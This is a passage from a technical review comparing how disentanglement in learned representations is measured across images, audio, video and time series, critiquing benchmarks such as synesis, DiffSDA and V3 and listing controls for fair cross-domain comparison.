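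An audio score also depends partly on the form of the input, a choice that image papers rarely need to make. Two pure tones that differ only by half a cycle sound the same, but their waveforms are opposites. A spectrogram that keeps only the energy at each frequency makes them identical. Speech models often use a mel spectrogram, which has narrow bands at low frequencies and wide ones at high frequencies, roughly as human hearing does. With 80 bands up to 8,000 Hz, neighbouring bands near the top are about 270 Hz apart, while SynTone's frequencies are only 19 Hz apart if evenly spaced. About 14 of SynTone's frequencies then fall between two bands, and only the balance of energy between the bands distinguishes them. DecVAE learned less well from raw waveforms than from mel features.

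In swap tests, people judge an image decoder's output directly, but a decoder that produces a spectrogram needs a second model to turn the spectrogram into sound. That model can blur a voice or garble a word even if the swap was correct. Running unswapped recordings through the same steps would show how much of the error the second model causes.

DecVAE has no decoder, so its swap test checks what probes predict from a code mixed from two frames. The evaluators replaced one part of a frame's code with the same part from a frame that differed in only one factor, such as the speaker, and counted how often the probe's prediction changed to match the donor frame. Swapping parts can change a probe's prediction even when no factor differs, so they repeated the swap with a frame that had the same labels and subtracted that result.

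## Comparing models across domains under one protocol

Some of these obstacles disappear if one team runs the same tests on image and audio data. Several teams have tried this since 2024, but each held different things constant, so their projects support different kinds of comparison.

### The same probes on photographs and speech

*Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* applies four tests to seven families of pretrained image models and eight speech models. The team released the tests as a software package, synesis. The image models include networks trained on labelled photographs, as well as SimCLR and DINO, which learn without labels. SimCLR learns to give two altered copies of a picture similar codes. The speech models include wav2vec2, HuBERT and Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of recordings. No model reserves part of its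 code for a particular factor, so the tests treat each code as a whole.

For informativeness, the image factors are the average hue, saturation and brightness of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The speech factor is the speaking rate in LibriSpeech recordings, in words per second.

To test equivariance, the evaluator changes the input by a known amount, such as by shifting its pitch, and checks whether the code changes predictably. One probe estimates the size of the change from the codes before and after it. Another predicts the new code from the original code and the size of the change. To test invariance, the evaluator degrades the input, using JPEG compression for images and reverberation for speech, and measures how similar the two codes are.

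To measure disentanglement, the evaluator trains a probe to predict one factor from the model's representation, alters a different factor in the input and records how much the probe's error changes. For example, if a probe's error in predicting a picture's saturation stays the same when the evaluator brightens the picture, the model represents saturation separately from brightness.

Models with similar informativeness often differed on the other tests. Whisper predicted speaking rate best, followed by HuBERT, but the speech models that did this well tended to be bad at predicting how time-stretching a recording would change its code. On photographs, DINO separated hue, saturation and brightness well, while a vision transformer trained on labels did poorly on most pairs.

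Separation can also hold in only one direction. With SimCLR, changing the brightness spoiled the predictions of saturation, but changing the saturation hardly affected the predictions of brightness. Part of such an effect can arise because brightening a picture can also change its saturation. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 100 and 100 has a saturation of 0.5. Doubling its brightness gives 255, 200 and 200, because no value can exceed 255, and its saturation falls to 0.22. The test is fair only if the evaluator recalculates the saturation after brightening the picture. This change in saturation can't fully explain SimCLR's result, since DINO did well on the same photographs.

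A small change in error can also mean that the probe predicts poorly. A probe that always predicts the average hue makes the same error however much the saturation changes. SimCLR separated hue from saturation well on this test, but probes also predicted both poorly from its codes, probably because its training altered colours at random and rewarded codes that ignored the changes. Its good result may therefore partly reflect missing colour information.

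The paper lists speaking rate, pitch and noise as factors for the disentanglement test on speech, but it reports disentanglement results only for ImageNet. Speaking rate comes from the transcripts, but pitch has no labels, so the speech test could only have measured whether changing pitch worsens predictions of speaking rate, not the reverse.

Synesis uses the same probe designs and training settings for images and audio, but not the same units or difficulty. An error in words per second has no equivalent in hue, and Synesis doesn't match the strength of its reverberation to that of its JPEG compression. The results therefore allow comparisons between HuBERT and Whisper, or between DINO and SimCLR, but not between HuBERT and DINO.

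### The framework applied to music

In *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation*, Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues (2026) measured disentanglement in audio by adapting synesis to three music models, each with one part for timbre and another for structure (notes and rhythm). They retrained all three on the same collection of synthesised music.

They also changed the disentanglement test. They trained one linear probe on the part of the representation meant for a factor and another on both parts joined together, then recorded the absolute difference between the two scores. A value near 0 is supposed to show good separation.

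| Model | Numbers in timbre and structure parts | Instrument accuracy, timbre part | Change with both parts | Note accuracy, structure part | Change with both parts | Tempo error, structure part | Change with both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-VQ-VAE | 1,024 and 1,024 | 0.982 | 0.002 | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.496 | 0.478 |
| TS-DSAE | 16 and 16 | 0.286 | 0.015 | 0.354 | 0.034 | 0.187 | 0.174 |
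| AFTER | 6 and 12 | 0.284 | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.009 | 0.745 | 0.382 |

SS-VQ-VAE's timbre part clearly contains note information, because adding it to the structure part raises note accuracy from 40% to 72%. Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues also conclude that little timbre leaks into the structure part, but their test can't support that conclusion, because the timbre part alone already identifies 98.2% of the instruments. Adding the structure part can therefore raise accuracy by at most 1.8 points, even if it holds a complete copy of the timbre. A probe on the structure part alone would show how much timbre information it contains.

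They call TS-DSAE the most balanced model and describe the effect of joining its parts as marginal. For tempo, though, joining them reduces the error by 0.174 out of 0.187, or 93%. With the timbre part added, the probe could recover almost all the tempo information it could not get from the structure part alone.

Synesis measures how a probe's error changes when the evaluator alters the input, while the music test measures how a score changes when the probe gets a second part of the code. Both results are called disentanglement, and 0 is the best value for both, but a 0.03 on music is not comparable to a 0.03 on ImageNet.

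### Six methods on video, audio and time series

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* comes closer to a single scale, with a benchmark that scores six methods between 0 and 1 on each of six datasets. Four contain short video clips: animated cartoon characters (Sprites), a moving version of 3D Shapes and two moving versions of dSprites. The fifth, dMelodies-WAV, has about 16,000 synthesised melodies that vary in instrument, key note, scale, rhythm and the direction of two arpeggios. The sixth contains air quality records from Beijing.

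The benchmark compares a VAE, a β-VAE, a sparse autoencoder, MGP-VAE, SKD (the Koopman model of Berman and colleagues) and SSM-SKD. The benchmark's own team designed SSM-SKD to improve on SKD.

Before scoring, the team matched the latent dimensions to the factors automatically, using the classifier-based method with boosted trees. This step affects the final score. On Sprites, switching from manual to automatic matching raised one of SKD's scores from 0.67 to 0.71 with no change to the model. Boosted trees can also miss a duplicate of a factor, as they did with the synthetic vowels, and a swap would then leave the missed copy unchanged.

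The multi-factor swap score keeps the part of the code for one factor and replaces the rest with values from another input. A judge, usually a classifier trained on real examples, labels the decoded result. The kept factor should still match the original, and the others should match it only by chance. The evaluator repeats this for every factor, then averages the accuracy for the kept factors with a term that is highest when the accuracy for the replaced factors is at chance. The sample score works the same way but draws the replacement values from the model's own distribution. Simpler versions of both scores test only whether the code separates what stays constant in a sequence from what changes.

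The team also tried a vision-language model, GPT-4o, as the judge for videos without labels. GPT-4o compares pairs of clips to identify which factors vary, lists possible values for each factor and picks one value per clip. On 100 clips of talking faces from VoxCeleb, it matched human labels for sex on every clip, for background colour on 92% and for shirt colour on 63%. On Sprites and 3D Shapes, it ranked the six methods almost exactly as the true labels did. But it judges pictures, so audio still needs a trained classifier, and a gap between video and audio swap scores may partly reflect a difference in quality between the judges.

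The benchmark also uses the three DCI scores and three consistency scores that measure whether fixed factors, such as hair colour, stay constant through a clip. The final score is a plain average of the applicable scores, with ten for video, five for audio and three for time series.

SSM-SKD scored 0.95 on Sprites and 0.55 on dMelodies-WAV. According to the paper's text, SSM-SKD ranks first on four of the six datasets, but in the results table it is alone in first place on five and tied with the VAE and β-VAE on the air quality records.

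These results depend partly on the tuning. For each method and dataset, the team drew about 100 random combinations of settings and used labels to choose the best on validation data. The plain VAE had only 12 possible combinations, while SSM-SKD had 7,776. Despite the similar number of draws, methods with more possible combinations had more chances to fit each dataset.

### Why 0.95 and 0.55 don't show that audio is harder

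The two averages cover different scores. Averaging only the five scores that video and audio share gives different results, as the table shows for SSM-SKD and SKD.

| Dataset | SSM-SKD, published | SSM-SKD, five shared scores | SKD, published | SKD, five shared scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprites | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| dSprites-Static | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
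| dSprites-Dynamic | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| dMelodies-WAV | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

SKD's published scores are 0.12 higher on both dSprites sets than on the melodies, but its shared scores are slightly lower on the dSprites sets. Much of this difference comes from the video-only scores, because some are easy to pass. On dSprites-Dynamic, SKD scored only 0.08 on modularity but 0.90 and 0.91 on two of the consistency scores. For SSM-SKD, however, the gap between Sprites and the melodies remains.

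That gap may come more from the factors than from sound. SSM-SKD stores everything that stays constant in a single vector and was designed to separate constant factors from one another. In Sprites, four of the five factors are constant through a clip, but in dMelodies-WAV only the instrument is constant, and the other five are musical patterns that unfold over time. The DCI scores also average each code over time, which can erase the order of events. A rising arpeggio and a falling one can contain the same notes, so their averages may be identical. A video set with one constant factor and five changing ones might be just as hard.

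Another problem with the swap scores is that a useless model doesn't score 0. If a decoder's outputs are unrelated to its inputs, the replaced factors match the original only by chance, which earns the full score for those factors. The kept factor also matches only by chance, so the expected score is halfway between chance accuracy and 1. Given the numbers of factor values in each dataset, this is 0.58 on Sprites, 0.60 on dSprites-Static and 0.64 on dMelodies-WAV.

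Two methods scored exactly 0.60 on dSprites-Static, and four of the six scored 0.63 on dMelodies-WAV with no variation between evaluation runs, so these models probably did no better than chance. SSM-SKD's 0.65 on dMelodies-WAV is also close to chance, while its 0.94 on Sprites is far above it. Correcting for chance therefore makes the audio result look worse.

But a swap can fail even when the code holds information about the factors. SKD's explicitness score was 0.64 on dMelodies-WAV and 0.58 on 3D Shapes, so its audio code holds a fair amount of that information. Its swap score was 0.80 on 3D Shapes but only 0.63, which is chance level, on dMelodies-WAV. The cause may be mixing of factors within the code, a decoder that produces poor sound, or a judge that can't label that sound. Running the judge on melodies that the model encoded and decoded without a swap would help separate these causes.

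The benchmark's team acknowledges that its swap and sample scores are hard to compare across datasets. They propose scaling each term from 0 to 1, averaging the kept and replaced factors separately, and combining the two averages with a weighted geometric mean.

### DiffSDA on faces and voices

In *DiffSDA*, Zisling, Naiman and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of diffusion model on video, speech and time series. Diffusion models learn to turn noise into data in small steps. An encoder gives each sequence one static code and a small dynamic code for every time step, and both guide the decoder. To move from video to audio, the team replaced one type of network in the model with a simpler one and kept the training objective.

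The speech evaluation is the same kind of speaker verification test that Chazaridis and colleagues ran, with the static code in place of the speaker code. The gap is again the difference between the two equal error rates (EERs).

| Model | TIMIT, static and dynamic EER | TIMIT gap | LibriSpeech, static and dynamic EER | LibriSpeech gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSVAE | 5.64% and 19.20% | 13.56 | 15.06% and 28.94% | 13.87 |
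| SPYL | 3.41% and 33.22% | 29.81 | 24.87% and 49.76% | 24.89 |
| DBSE | 3.50% and 34.62% | 31.11 | 16.75% and 22.61% | 5.86 |
| DiffSDA | 4.43% and 46.72% | 42.29 | 11.02% and 45.94% | 34.93 |

The paper reports a gap of 5.58 for DBSE on LibriSpeech, but the two error rates differ by 5.86. DiffSDA's lead on TIMIT comes entirely from its dynamic code, since the static codes of SPYL and DBSE identify speakers better than its static code does. DBSE is second on TIMIT and last on LibriSpeech, though both datasets contain read English. Changing the dataset can therefore reorder the methods even within one domain.

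For video, Zisling and colleagues used different measures. A classifier tried to recognise the facial expression in clips from MUG, a dataset of labelled expressions, after the model had replaced the person's identity. It was right for 81.15% of DiffSDA's clips and 86.90% of DBSE's. The classifier was over 99% accurate on real clips, but when they examined some of its errors on the swapped clips, they found faces that showed the right expression. They therefore added two measures that need no labels, the distance between face-recognition codes and the distance between facial landmarks. DiffSDA beat SPYL and DBSE on landmark distance in all four video datasets.

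The landmark result is hard to attribute to the dynamic code alone. The decoder starts from noise, and for each swap the team calculated this noise from the clip that supplies the movement, because this improved the results. The movement can therefore reach the output through the noise as well as the dynamic code. The noise may also matter for speech. If it can carry detail that the two codes leave out, a dynamic code can lose the voice without making reconstruction worse, while a VAE has to keep that detail in its codes.

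DiffSDA's code size also changes with the dataset. The dynamic code has 4 numbers per time step on TIMIT, 2 on LibriSpeech and 12 on VoxCeleb. In a separate experiment on VoxCeleb, the share of swapped clips that kept the right identity fell from 64% to 18% when the dynamic code grew from 16 numbers to 128. The paper thus shows that one design works in several domains, but not whether it separates faces better than voices.

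### V3 on digits, notes and speech

The V3 method offers the closest match between an image test and an audio test. *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Content and Style via Variance-Invariance Constraints* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases V3 on how content and style vary. In a handwritten phone number, the digits are the content. They change from one position to the next, but all phone numbers draw on the same ten digits. The ink colour is the style, which stays the same within a number but differs between numbers.

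V3 cuts each sample into fragments and gives each fragment a content part and a style part. The content part must be one entry from a short learned list, the codebook. Training measures how far apart the parts are, on average, within each sample and between samples, and penalises the model until, for example, style varies several times as much between samples as within them.

Wu and colleagues tested V3 on pictures of digits in eight ink colours and on recordings of 12 pitches played by 12 instruments. Both sets are synthetic and have one content factor and one style factor. For each fragment, the evaluator ranks the others by how similar their codes are to its code and checks whether those with the same label come first. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect ranking and about the share of fragments with the same label for a random one. The codebook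 here has as many entries as there are digits or pitches.

| | Pictures of digits | Recordings of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Digit or pitch from the content part | 83.2% | 89.9% |
| Digit or pitch from the style part | 12.8% | 8.9% |
| Random ranking | 10% | 8.3% |
| Colour or instrument from the style part | 95.4% | 87.5% |
| Colour or instrument from the content part | 14.9% | 9.3% |
| Random ranking | 12.5% | 8.3% |

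Leakage is small in both domains. The content part is better for the notes and the style part is better for the images, so neither domain is clearly easier. Doubling the codebook raises the content score to 93.0% for digits but lowers it to 76.2% for pitches, so a comparison at that size would make the images look much easier. Even the original two models aren't perfectly matched, because the audio network has 55 million parameters and the image network has 20 million, and the audio network's V3 penalty has ten times the weight.

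On natural data, the tests depended on which labels were available. Linear probes on V3's content part did better on speech than on photographs, identifying 52.1% of speech sounds in LibriSpeech and 40.6% of photographed house digits, although there are 39 speech sounds and only ten digits. But V3 separated content from style much less cleanly in speech than in the synthetic notes. Probes on the style part also identified 40.4% of the speech sounds, and the style part's equal error rate for recognising speakers was 42.5%, close to guessing.

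Although V3 is described as unsupervised, it also needs the start and end of each fragment as input. For speech, these boundaries came from aligning the recordings with their transcripts.

### What a valid comparison would hold fixed

A difference between two scores can be put down to images and audio only if little else differs. That requires at least seven controls:

1. The factors should match in number, in how many values each one takes and in whether they change over time. Synthetic data makes this easy. For example, V3's 12 pitches and 12 instruments could be paired with 12 symbols in 12 colours. Equal counts don't guarantee equal difficulty, however. A linear classifier on the raw input identified 99.0% of the actions in Sprites but only 31.8% of the speech sounds in LibriSpeech. The evaluator could add noise to the easier set until a classifier trained with labels does equally well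 on both.

2. Every model should get the same supervision, including the less visible kinds, such as boundaries taken from transcripts and labels used to choose settings.

3. Code size should follow the same rule in both domains. Giving every model the same number of dimensions isn't enough, because a picture and a recording may need different amounts of space. Testing each model at several sizes and comparing the whole curves would show whether the ranking depends on the size, as it does for V3's codebook.

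4. The probes should have the same design, and there should be both a linear and a nonlinear one. In the synesis tests, a nonlinear probe reduced the error for brightness by 36 points for the supervised vision transformer, while for several audio models the linear probe did better on pitch shifts or noise. In swap tests, the judges should be equally accurate on decoded outputs, not just on real examples.

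5. The tuning budget should be equal in practice as well as on paper. Each method should have the same number of attempts, drawn from a range of settings wide enough to use them.

6. Each model should have several training runs with different random seeds. The error ranges in the six-dataset benchmark come from repeating the evaluation five times, which can't reveal how much luck in training contributed. In Locatello and colleagues' image experiments, that luck was large.

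7. All datasets should use the same scores, with 0 for guessing and 1 for the best result that the labels allow.

Even with these controls, a benchmark with one audio dataset can't separate the effect of audio from the quirks of that dataset. On the five shared scores, SSM-SKD averages 0.84 across the four video sets, with a range of 0.64 to 0.95, and scores 0.55 on the melodies. If scores for video sets follow a bell curve, a fifth video set would land at least as far from the video average as the melodies do about one time in five. SKD's score on the melodies falls inside the range of its video scores.
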